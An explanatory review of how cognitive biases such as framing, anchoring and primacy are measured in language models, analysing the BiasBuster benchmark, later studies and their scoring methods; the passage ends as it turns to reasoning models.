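# Cognitive biases in language models: how to test for them in decisions, and whether training removes them

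## What a cognitive bias is, and why a language model might have one

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement or choice caused by something that, by a stated norm, should not matter. Psychologists have studied such biases in people since the 1970s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show some similar patterns. These patterns matter more as people turn to the models for help with decisions.

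Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, had OpenAI's model GPT-4 play a university admissions officer and gave it fictional student profiles one at a time. They changed only the wording of the question. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of the students when asked whether it would admit each one, and 78.0% when asked whether it would reject each one.

The problem is the gap between the two figures. Either could be reasonable alone, since a strict officer might admit a third of the applicants and a lenient one three quarters. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of six biases in seven models, Kraishan (2026) uses "bias" in this sense, to mean sensitivity to an irrelevant feature of the question, not the quality of either answer. Calling this a bias doesn't imply that the model has a mind. Echterhoff and colleagues hold that language models have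 no cognition, and speak only of patterns that functionally resemble human bias. Because a model's answers are partly random, a single changed answer is weak evidence of bias, which is a difference in the average over many answers.

### The norms, and the biases that depart from them

A norm is the standard used to judge whether a choice is biased. It need not describe how anyone behaves. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) point out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that decision theory began as a model of an idealised decision maker, not of real people. Most tests for bias in language models use one of three norms.

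The simplest standard for rational choice is that equivalent questions should get the same answer. Framing bias violates this standard. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time 22% chose the certain option. Either preference is permissible, but it should not depend on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or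 as deaths.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

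Several other biases fall under the same norm:

- Status quo bias is a preference for the existing state of affairs. Echterhoff and colleagues modelled their test of it on work by Samuelson and Zeckhauser from 1988, in which people chose whether to keep or switch a car brand or an investment, and tended to stay with what they had.
- Primacy bias is extra weight on whatever comes first. People choosing from a list generally favour the option at the top, as Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) note in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field.
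- Belief bias is the influence of prior knowledge on verdicts about logic, in the description that Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) give in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is a valid argument, because the conclusion follows from the premises. People are nonetheless inclined to reject such arguments when they know the conclusion to be false, and to accept bad arguments for things they believe.

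The second norm is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability after seeing evidence. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Base-rate neglect is the failure to use the odds before the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Any one sketch is the same evidence in both cases, so the odds of "engineer" should be (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or about 5.4, times as high in the first case. People gave nearly the same answers in both. When a sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, they put the chance of an engineer at 50%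 whichever proportions they had been told. Without a sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

The third norm, expected utility, applies to choices with uncertain results. If an option leads to outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where u(x) is the value of outcome x to the person choosing. A rational chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility. Money already spent is gone under every option, so it should not affect the comparison. The sunk cost bias is the tendency to let it, as when people put more money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. (Kraishan tests a closely related bias called "escalation of commitment".) The decoy effect is a change of preference between two options when a third, plainly worse than one of them, is added. Suppose a shopper is torn between a cheap laptop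 and a better, more expensive one. Adding a third laptop that costs as much as the expensive one but performs worse tends to push people towards the expensive one, although neither of the original two has changed. Other departures from expected utility concern risk itself, including loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and the certainty effect (giving extra weight to a sure outcome).

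### Cognitive bias and social bias

In everyday talk about AI, "bias" usually means social bias, meaning stereotypes and unequal treatment of groups such as women or ethnic minorities. Echterhoff and colleagues trace social bias to social and cultural background, and cognitive bias to the way people process information, which is often influenced by how a task is set up. The wording of a question can therefore harm an applicant who doesn't belong to any disadvantaged group.

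Cognitive bias and stereotyping overlap. Tversky and Kahneman describe "Steve", a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. People judge him likely to be a librarian because he fits the stereotype, and they neglect the base rate, which is that farmers far outnumber librarians. Echterhoff and colleagues tested for a similar overlap in models by presenting the same student once as a man and once as a woman, and asking whether the student was good at mathematics.

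However, cognitive biases and social stereotypes call for different treatment. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) observe that people broadly agree on removing social stereotypes from AI systems, but hardly anyone has discussed whether cognitive biases should be removed too.

### How a model is trained

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Each error slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow a request, because a question on a web page may well be followed by another question rather than an answer.

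Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model. In instruction tuning, developers give the model example requests with good answers, and it learns to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, and the first model then learns to write answers that the second scores highly. Some developers go on to make reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Users can often cap the length of this working, though Kraishan found that two of the four reasoning models tested regularly exceeded the cap.

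### Where a bias could come from

The usual explanation for biases in models is that they come from human writing. Sumita and colleagues say that cognitive biases affect what people write, so a model that learns from that writing can acquire them. Dentella and colleagues describe how this might happen even if nobody states a biased opinion. Models reproduce the most common patterns of word use, and those patterns carry traces of how people think. For example, if people write more warmly about a treatment with a 90% survival rate than about one with a 10% mortality rate, a model that predicts their words well will pick up the difference.

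Fine-tuning may also introduce biases, in two ways. Instruction data often contain answers written by people, some involving reasoning and decisions, and Itzhak and colleagues consider it plausible that models learn human-like biases from them. Preference ratings could have the same effect if raters favour answers that share their own biases. *CBEval* (2024), a framework for testing five biases, cites evidence of more bias in models after RLHF than in their pretrained versions. That comparison alone does not show that the ratings caused the increase, because models trained with RLHF have usually had instruction tuning as well.

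If models inherit their biases from people, which is still a hypothesis, those biases should mostly run in the human direction, but many do not. Of the six biases that Kraishan tested, only anchoring ran in the human direction, and four of the others ran the opposite way in all seven models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that most models, unlike people, tend to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice flips with the wording of the question. By comparing models with and without fine-tuning, they concluded that this tendency probably arises when developers turn a model into a chatbot. It might also explain part of GPT-4's behaviour as an admissions officer. Refusing to admit and refusing to reject are both ways of saying no, and GPT-4 did each more often than not, so what looks like the human framing effect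 could have a different cause.

One rival explanation is the model's architecture, the design of the network, which is fixed before it learns anything. The network has many layers, and in each layer a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's representation. A rule called the causal mask restricts this mixing to earlier tokens. If a text has three tokens, and each layer averages every token with all the tokens before it, the last token holds equal shares of all three after one layer. After two layers, the shares are 11/18 from the first token, 5/18 from the second and 2/18 from the third, because information from the first token also reaches the last one through the second. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches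 100% as layers are added.

Real models also have residual connections, which carry each token's own representation forward from layer to layer. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, includes these connections and derives a U-shaped curve, in which tokens at the start and very end of a text strongly influence the output and those in the middle have little influence. Chowdhury then measured the same shape in an untrained 24-layer network with random weights. So a tilt towards the first option in a list could have a cause unrelated to human writing. However, Chowdhury measured how strongly each position can affect the output, not which options a trained model picks.

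Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, make the bolder claim that the causal mask makes both primacy and anchoring unavoidable. Their proofs do not quite establish this. For anchoring, they argue that an earlier number always leaves some trace in the network's state when it produces an estimate. But that trace need not move the estimate towards the number, and training might lead the network to cancel it out. For primacy, they assume that a model's output depends on the position of its tokens, which is close to what they set out to prove. Their experiment is more informative. They placed an irrelevant number at different points in an eight-sentence text, and across 12 models the pattern of estimates fitted a curve on which the number has less influence the later it appears. All 12 models had already been trained on human text, so this result also cannot show whether the bias comes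 from the architecture or from that text.

The other possible explanation for an apparent bias is a flaw in the test. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier work on models' moral choices and found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter the answers. They concluded that the earlier findings could not be upheld. If a model favors a particular label, a careless test will make it appear to prefer whichever option has that label. Familiar questions are also a problem, because a model may have seen a famous psychology problem and its textbook solution during pretraining. Echterhoff and colleagues wrote new admissions prompts for this reason.

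These explanations can all be true at once, even of the same bias. Retraining models can separate some of them. Itzhak and colleagues did this and found evidence that the biases come mainly from pretraining, with smaller contributions from fine-tuning data and chance.

### Whether a bias is a fault

Some psychologists doubt that human biases are errors at all. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called the mental shortcuts behind them "quite useful" in general. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose that human thinking makes the best use of limited computing power, and that a bias can result from a sensible trade-off between accuracy and effort. In anchoring, the standard example, a person starts from a number and adjusts it step by step. Each step takes time, so the person has to stop somewhere. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found in two experiments that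 people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, as a sensible trade-off would require.

Dentella and colleagues extend the doubt to language models. They argue that a frame can carry information. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment in positive terms because the alternatives are worse. They add that correcting a bias always means choosing a norm, and that this choice is never neutral.

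One objection is that a model's limits differ from a person's. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) attributes the character of human thought to limited time, computation and communication with other minds, and argues that AI systems need not face the same problems. A shortcut that makes sense for a tired admissions officer with 200 files to read does not have the same justification in a system that can read each file afresh. Models do have limits of their own, such as the causal mask, and a bias could be a good response to those. But if models were biased because they were saving computation, more computation should reduce the bias. Kraishan tested this by letting four reasoning models write longer stretches of working, and found no reliable fall in bias in any of them. The test was small, with 30 scenarios, and one model barely varied how much working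 it wrote.

Dentella and colleagues' point about frames is harder to dismiss because it holds in some cases and not others. A patient may well learn something from a doctor's choice of words. But in the admissions test, the researchers varied the wording themselves and kept the profiles fixed, so the word "reject" gave no information about the student.

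## Matched prompts for one decision: the BiasBuster benchmark

A test for cognitive bias usually starts from matched prompts, two versions of one question that differ only in the feature suspected of causing the bias. The version without the feature is the control, and the version with it is the treatment. If a model's average answer differs reliably between them, the feature caused the difference, since nothing else changed. Writing such prompts and choosing a measure of the difference are both harder than they sound.

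Both difficulties come up in BiasBuster, the benchmark behind the admissions example in the previous section. Echterhoff and colleagues used it to test for five biases in university admissions decisions, where inconsistency can harm an applicant. They also used it to compare ways of reducing bias.

### The setting and the prompts

In three of the five tests, the model plays an admissions officer who reads invented student profiles. One applicant, for example, has a degree in software testing from a university in Islamabad, a grade point average of 3.5, a quantitative score of 144 on the GRE (an American entrance test for graduate study) and reference letters rated 9 out of 10. In the other two tests, the model plays a professor who must pick one of four students for a research lab. Echterhoff and colleagues wrote templates with gaps for details such as country, degree and scores, so they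 could easily produce thousands of prompts.

They sort the biases into three classes, according to where the bias enters:

- Prompt-based bias comes from the user's wording. Framing, status quo and group attribution bias belong here.
- Sequential bias comes from the model's own earlier answers. Their version of anchoring is the only example.
- Inherent bias comes from the training data and needs no trigger in the wording. Primacy bias is the only example.

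This kind of test can't justify the label "inherent", because a preference for the first option could also come from the network's architecture.

The dataset contains 13,465 prompts, of which 5,449 test for anchoring. The status quo test has 1,008 questions, each with and without a default option, for a total of 2,016 prompts. The versions without a default also serve as the primacy test. The framing test has 1,000 prompts in each of three versions (admit, reject and neutral), as does the group attribution test (female, male and neutral).

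### What each test varies

The framing test changes only the final question, which is either "Will you admit this student?" or "Will you reject this student?" The model reads the student's profile, is told that about 30 in 100 applicants get in, and must answer with one word, "admit" or "reject". The score is the difference between the admission rates under the two questions, which should be zero.

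Group attribution bias is the tendency to apply an impression of a group to each of its members. The test presents the same student profile in two versions, one about "the female student" and the other about "the male student". The model classifies the student as good at maths or not and adds a sentence of explanation. The score is the difference between the share of women and the share of men it classifies as good at maths.

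In the status quo test, the model chooses among four students, labelled A to D, from a pool of 16. The treatment adds that the professor has already worked with Student A during a summer internship, and puts the word "Retain" before that student's name. Echterhoff and colleagues rotate the students so that each appears in every position, so a model that always chose the best student would choose each letter a quarter of the time. They count it as status quo bias if the model chooses the default student well over 25% of the time.

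That threshold is risky because the default is also the first option on the list. A model with a strong preference for first options would choose it more than 25% of the time even if the internship had no effect. It is safer to compare with the control, in which Student A is first but isn't the default, as Echterhoff and colleagues do when they discuss their results. It is also debatable whether the internship is irrelevant. The prompt doesn't indicate whether it went well, but a real professor might reasonably prefer a known student to three strangers.

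The primacy test uses the same lists without the internship. The rotation evens out the quality of the students across positions, so a model that chooses A or B much more often than C or D favours early options. However, the first option is always labelled "A", and the other letters are fixed too, so the test cannot separate a preference for the position from a preference for the letter.

BiasBuster's anchoring test measures how a model's earlier decisions influence its later ones, an effect Echterhoff had previously studied in human decision-makers. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, it doesn't plant a number as the anchor. The model judges a series of students in one conversation, where it can still see all the previous profiles and its own decisions. Echterhoff and colleagues then present the same students in a different order. Each student should get the same decision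 regardless of the order.

The prompt also gives a typical admission rate of 30%, which makes this norm less secure. An officer who treats that figure as a quota and has just admitted four students in a row has some reason to be stricter with the fifth.

### How the anchoring score works

The anchoring score is the least transparent of the five. Let r be the model's overall admission rate, and let s be the share of orderings in which it admits one particular student. Echterhoff and colleagues treat each as a pair of probabilities, (r, 1 − r) and (s, 1 − s), and take the Euclidean distance between the pairs:

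√[(s − r)² + ((1 − s) − (1 − r))²] = √2 × |s − r|

They divide this by √2, its largest possible value, which leaves |s − r|, the gap between a student's admission rate and the overall rate. This gap is the student's score, and the model's score is the average over all students. Echterhoff and colleagues read a high average as confidence and a low one as a sign that earlier decisions may be swaying later ones.

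The reasoning behind this is that a model which ignores the order should admit some students every time and others never, so that individual rates lie far from the overall rate. But how far they can lie depends on the overall rate. Take a perfectly consistent model. A share r of the students always get in, and each of them is 1 − r away from the overall rate. The remaining 1 − r never get in, and each of them is r away. The average is

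r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r)

This equals 0.5 if the model admits half the students and 0.18 if it admits a tenth. No model with the same admission rate can have a higher average, so the score never exceeds 0.5, although the scale runs to 1.

A low score can therefore come from a low admission rate, without any effect of order. GPT-4 scored 0.250, which is the perfect score for a model that admits about 15% of students but only half the perfect score for one that admits 50%. Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 0.079, which is the perfect score at an admission rate of about 4%. Echterhoff and colleagues don't report the admission rates from this test, so we can't tell whether the low scores reflect order effects or low admission rates. Dividing each score by 2r(1 − r), where r is the admission rate, would solve this by making the perfect score 1 for every model.

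Chance affects the score too. A model that tossed a fair coin for every student would score close to 0 over a very large number of orderings, but about 0.19 on average over four. Because the score leaves out the sign of s − r, it also can't show whether a model becomes more generous or stricter after admitting someone.

### What four models did

Echterhoff and colleagues tested GPT-4, its cheaper predecessor GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two sizes of Llama 2. The first version of the paper, *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, February 2024), contains the same figures, so the results are for models from 2023 and the very start of 2024.

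| Model | Admitted when asked "admit?" | Admitted when asked "reject?" | Women rated good at maths | Men rated good at maths | Anchoring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.5% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 0.362 |
| GPT-4 | 37.5% | 78.0% | 36.5% | 34.5% | 0.250 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.200 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 25.7% | 57.8% | 0.079 |

GPT-4's admission rate was 40.5 percentage points higher when it was asked whether to reject a student than when it was asked whether to admit one, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 16.5 points lower. The Llama models rejected nearly every student under both questions, so the small gaps between their admission rates are not evidence that they resist framing.

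Only Llama-2-7B showed a large gap in line with the stereotype about women and maths. It rated women as good at maths 32.1 percentage points less often than men with the same profiles. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women by 8.5 points. To save money, Echterhoff and colleagues ran the OpenAI models on 400 prompts per experiment, presumably 200 students in each version, so GPT-4's gap of 2 points amounts to only four students.

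The bar charts of the lab-selection results show that models tended to choose A or B more often than C or D. In the status quo results, every model except GPT-4 chose Student A less often when the prompt mentioned the internship. If that shift is reliable, it is a reversed bias, meaning it runs opposite to the bias people show.

### Was GPT-4 just saying no?

GPT-4's 40.5-point gap has at least two possible explanations. The wording may have changed how GPT-4 weighed the profile, as framing affects people's judgments. Or GPT-4 may have tended to answer no to whatever the question proposed, a possibility raised in the previous section.

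A simple calculation separates a model's view of the students from its reaction to the question. It comes from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of how 2026 models answer moral dilemmas. Let p₊ be the admission rate when "yes" would mean admitting the student, and p₋ the rate when "no" would. For GPT-4 these are 0.375 and 0.780. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.155

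b = p₊ − p₋ = −0.405

Both z and b run from −1 to 1. The value of z estimates the model's stance with the effect of the question cancelled out, and here it slightly favours admission. It corresponds to an average admission rate of about 58%, almost twice the 30% stated in the prompt. The value of b measures how the question shifts the model's answers, and here it is negative, which means a shift towards "no". For GPT-3.5 Turbo, b is +0.165, a shift towards "yes".

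The calculation measures the pull but doesn't explain it. Huang points out that an ordinary yes/no question mixes three possible causes. A model may favour the word "no", its position in the list of permitted answers, or the decision to reject the proposal. We can't separate these causes using only one pair of questions.

BiasBuster's answer format rules out two of these. GPT-4 had to reply "admit" or "reject", and the instruction listed those words in the same order under both questions. If GPT-4 had favoured one of the words, or whichever came first, its admission rate would have moved in the same direction under both questions. That would affect z but would not by itself create a gap of this kind. GPT-4 never had to write "no", so a leaning towards "no" could produce the result only if it meant a leaning against the proposed action.

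Do models have such a leaning? Cheung, Maier and Lieder's work on moral dilemmas suggests that many do. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, seems to support them. Braun set out to find whether models share the human habit of agreeing with survey questions, and concluded from tests on legal texts that in English they prefer "no" instead, even where "no" means agreement. (German and Polish showed no clear pattern.)

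But Braun's own counts don't show a preference for "no". One version of each question asked whether the model agreed with a claim, for instance that a sentence is a definition, and another asked whether it disagreed. A model that prefers "no" would reject the claim under "agree" and accept it under "disagree". GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, accepted the claim in 42% of the English cases under "agree" and 43% under "disagree", so the change of verb made almost no difference. The other four models leaned towards "yes" by 20 to 30 points. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers under "disagree" with the number of original rejections. But answering "no" to "disagree" means accepting the claim, so those answers should be compared with the original acceptances. On that basis, "no" became rarer in all five models.

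Huang's results also give little support to the idea that GPT-4 was turning proposals down. The study's largest leaning towards "no" was b = −0.91, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, with −0.70 due to the word and −0.21 to its position. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and balanced everything else, the model's pull towards either verdict was indistinguishable from zero. That type of leaning would have little effect in BiasBuster's format. Some newer models did have a strong pull towards the affirmative verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored +0.42 on this measure with reasoning off, although an ordinary flipped question had shown almost no leaning. These models differ from GPT-4 and answered different questions, so their results don't settle what GPT-4 was doing in 2024.

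The most telling evidence comes from one of BiasBuster's debiasing experiments, in which GPT-4 first rewrote the prompts to remove anything that might bias a reader. The final question became something like "What is your decision for this applicant?" If GPT-4 had simply been turning down proposals, its admission rate on this neutral question should have fallen between the rates for the two original questions, 37.5% and 78.0%. Instead, GPT-4 admitted 27.0% of the students with the rewritten "admit" prompts and 28.0% with the rewritten "reject" prompts. Admission rates were therefore higher with both original questions than with the neutral one, and a tendency to answer "no" cannot explain the higher rate with the "admit" question.

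However, the rewriting changed more than the final question. In the example Echterhoff and colleagues print, it also removed the student's gender and added an instruction to rely only on the information provided. The first version of their paper warned that small changes in wording can shift a model's decisions considerably. A cleaner check would use the 1,000 neutral framing prompts in the dataset, but the published results cover only the two slanted versions. For now, a leaning against the proposed action could explain part of GPT-4's gap, but probably not the whole pattern.

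### The same prompts on later models

In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) reused the admissions prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They mainly studied whether giving a model a personality changes its biases, but they also ran each model without one.

Without a personality, the framing gap was much smaller than GPT-4's. GPT-4o admitted 43.8% of students when asked about admitting them and 50.1% when asked about rejecting them. The gaps in the other three models were between 1 and 5 points. The gender gap had also nearly disappeared, at no more than 2 points in any model. Better models may explain the smaller gaps, but He and Liu also changed the test slightly. For instance, their instruction listed "reject" before "admit", so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2024.

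The runs with personalities show that the framing score can easily mislead. When the prompt described GPT-4o as extraverted, the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 0.2, which He and Liu record as a reduction in bias. But the gap shrank because GPT-4o was now rejecting almost everyone, admitting only about 2% of students under either question.

He and Liu redesigned the anchoring test so that its score shows the direction of the effect, which is an important improvement. They showed the model one earlier student with a fixed decision, either "admit" or "reject", and then asked about a second student. The score is the second student's admission rate after an "admit" minus the rate after a "reject". GPT-4o admitted 24.2% after an admission and 13.0% after a rejection, so it tended to follow the earlier decision. Llama3-70B did the reverse, admitting 46.0% after an admission and 70.3% after a rejection.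 The original score would not have distinguished these two patterns. A drawback of the new design is that the earlier decision no longer comes from the model, so the test measures the influence of a precedent rather than of the model's own past choices.

He and Liu's status quo results are harder to interpret because they compared the default student's share with the average share of the other three, without subtracting the control. GPT-4o chose the default 35.0% of the time, against an average of 21.7% for each alternative. This might be status quo bias, or GPT-4o might just tend to choose the first option. Llama3-70B chose the default only 1.0% of the time. A preference for early options would have raised that figure, so a reversed bias is more likely, but without the control, we can't rule out that the model avoids option A even when it isn't the default.

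Later models have shown the same preference for early options on other material. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice opinion questions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model. All three picked the first option between 77% and 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% for random choice. This is weaker evidence than BiasBuster's rotation, because the models may have preferred the first answer wherever it appeared in the list. But in a separate set of paired comparisons, the choice depended on the order of the two options in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

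### One scenario and five biases

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues object that BiasBuster covers only five biases and a single scenario. It omits several well-known biases, including the decoy effect and the sunk cost bias, so He and Liu had to write new scenarios to test for those. Testing in a single scenario also does not show whether a model that is sensitive to framing in admissions would be equally sensitive when it advises a patient or a manager.

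Malberg and colleagues measured how repetitive BiasBuster's prompts are and compared them with the prompts in their own dataset, which spans 200 management scenarios. They used Self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts in a dataset share the same sequences of words, up to a maximum of 1. BiasBuster scored 0.96 and their dataset scored 0.72. The prompts' average similarity in meaning was also higher for BiasBuster, at 0.65 compared with 0.54 for theirs.

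Some of this repetition is deliberate, because the two prompts in a matched pair have to be nearly identical for the comparison to work. Different pairs don't have to resemble each other, but in BiasBuster they mostly do. The framing test has 1,000 prompts in each version, all built on essentially the same question. More profiles give a more precise estimate of how a model reacts to that question, but no information about how it would react to another phrasing. If one odd phrase in the "reject" question caused GPT-4's gap, testing another thousand students would have produced the same gap. This is why Huang used 12 differently worded pairs for each dilemma.

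## Many biases on one scale, and what current models show

Malberg and colleagues' broader benchmark covers 30 biases, each in 200 managerial scenarios, and scores them all between −1 and 1. Other researchers have since used it to test whether reasoning reduces a model's biases and whether a biased user makes them worse.

### How the benchmark works

Malberg and colleagues chose the biases from a published list of 188. They counted the management publications that mentioned each one and kept the 30 most discussed biases that they could test in a language model. They then used GPT-4o to write the 200 scenarios, eight for each of 25 industry groups, and reviewed them. In one, a clinical operations manager at a drug company must decide whether to go ahead with a Phase 3 trial.

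For each bias, the researchers wrote a control template and a treatment template, with gaps that GPT-4o fills with details from a scenario. Gaps that appear in both templates get the same text, so the prompts stay matched. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager who must set a budget for promoting a new service. The control asks how much to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, then asks the same question.

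The test covers 30 biases in 200 scenarios, with five variants of each combination, for a total of 30,000 pairs of prompts. In tests that use random values, such as the anchor, the variants differ in those values. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 pairs by hand and found flaws in three.

The model can reason freely before it chooses, and a second prompt then extracts its choice. All answers are on an ordinal scale (a list of options in a fixed order). The scale has 11 options for percentages and 7 for other judgements, ranging for example from "very likely" for one opinion to "very likely" for the other.

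Some tests swap two options between the versions, rather than adding an irrelevant feature to the treatment, and look for a consistent preference. In the loss aversion test, the model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble, and the second version lists them in the opposite order. A model that takes the sure gain both times counts as loss-averse. If the sure gain is a, the gamble has equal chances of winning λa and losing a, so its average payoff is (λ − 1)a/2. This is higher than the sure gain only when λ is more than 3, but Malberg and colleagues require λ to be more than 2 and describe the gamble as the better option on average. When λ is between 2 and 3, the test can therefore count a model as loss-averse for choosing the option with the higher average payoff.

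### Two ways to score the answers

The simplest bias score for these tests comes from Kraishan, who reused some of them:

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, whichever makes the score positive when the shift is in the human direction. If a model's average answer on an 11-point scale is 5.0 without an anchor and 7.4 with a high anchor, the shift is upwards. People's answers would also shift upwards, so k = 1 and s = 2.4/10 = 0.24, or about a quarter of the length of the scale.

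Malberg and colleagues use a different formula, which in its most common form divides the difference between two single answers by the larger of the two. One step therefore counts for more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. On a 7-point scale, a move between options 1 and 2 scores 1/2 = 0.50, and one between options 6 and 7 scores 1/7 = 0.14. Kraishan's formula gives 1/6 = 0.17 for both. The sizes of scores from the two formulas can't be compared, although their signs should agree.

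### Results for 20 models from 2024

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers. The average score was positive for 24 of the 30 biases, meaning the average shift was in the same direction as in humans. The highest average score was for information bias, the habit of requesting more information even when it could not change the decision.

| Bias | Average score over 20 models |
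|---|---|
| Information bias | +0.54 |
| Framing | +0.41 |
| Anchoring | +0.39 |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 |
| Availability | +0.11 |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 |
| Status quo bias | −0.42 |
| Disposition effect | −0.69 |

The two strongly negative scores, for the disposition effect and status quo bias, both reflect a preference for change. The disposition effect is people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, but the models preferred to sell the losing investments. They also tended to choose the alternative over the status quo, which fits the possible reversal in BiasBuster's status quo test.

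Some averages hide large differences between models. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. GPT-4o scored 0.00 on it and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.72. (Three other models from 2024 showed biases in all four of the families that Huang and colleagues tested with CogBias.)

Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between the strength of a model's biases and its size or general ability. But they measured strength by ignoring whether scores were positive or negative, which makes inconsistency look like bias. A program that picked options at random averaged about 0 with the signs kept, as it should, but 0.54 without them. The real models scored between 0.30 and 0.40 without signs. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored lowest, and it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. The lack of a link is therefore weak evidence that size makes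 no difference.

### Size and prompt detail in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, did find an effect of model size. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases. A program filled each template with 25 sets of details and produced every scenario at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. The researchers ran these on 45 models, some at several randomness settings, and collected more than 2.8 million responses.

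These tests have no control condition. Each scenario has an answer that counts as biased, and a model's susceptibility is the share of its responses that give that answer. Average susceptibility ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters.

The Qwen2.5 family shows the effect of size most clearly, because it comes in seven sizes. Average susceptibility fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 40.5% at 3 billion and 30.6% at both 32 billion and 72 billion. Knipper and colleagues conclude that gains level off after about 32 billion parameters. They also give a figure of 39.5% for the benefit of large models, but it is hard to interpret because they describe it in the abstract as the share of cases in which size reduces bias and in the conclusion as the largest reduction.

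Some of the improvement probably reflects greater skill rather than less bias. In one of the framing examples, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%. But a model that can't convert a mortality rate into a success rate may pick the wrong surgeon without being swayed by the positive wording. A matched control that gave both surgeons' success rates would separate the two explanations.

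More detailed prompts usually reduced bias, though only a little on average. The share of responses without the biased answer rose from 61.0% at the lowest level of detail to 65.5% at the highest. The biggest gain was for availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind), where the share rose from 72.2% to 87.1% at the fourth level. Overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation, got worse, with the share falling from 66.7% to 52.3% at the third level. Besides added facts, prompts at the third and fourth levels often included instructions to weigh each option carefully or to be objective, so part of the gain may come from the debiasing effect of these instructions.

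### Reasoning models and their siblings

Many psychologists attribute human biases to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can correct. If written reasoning works like deliberation, reasoning models should be less biased than other models, and longer reasoning should reduce bias further. Kraishan tested both predictions in October 2026.

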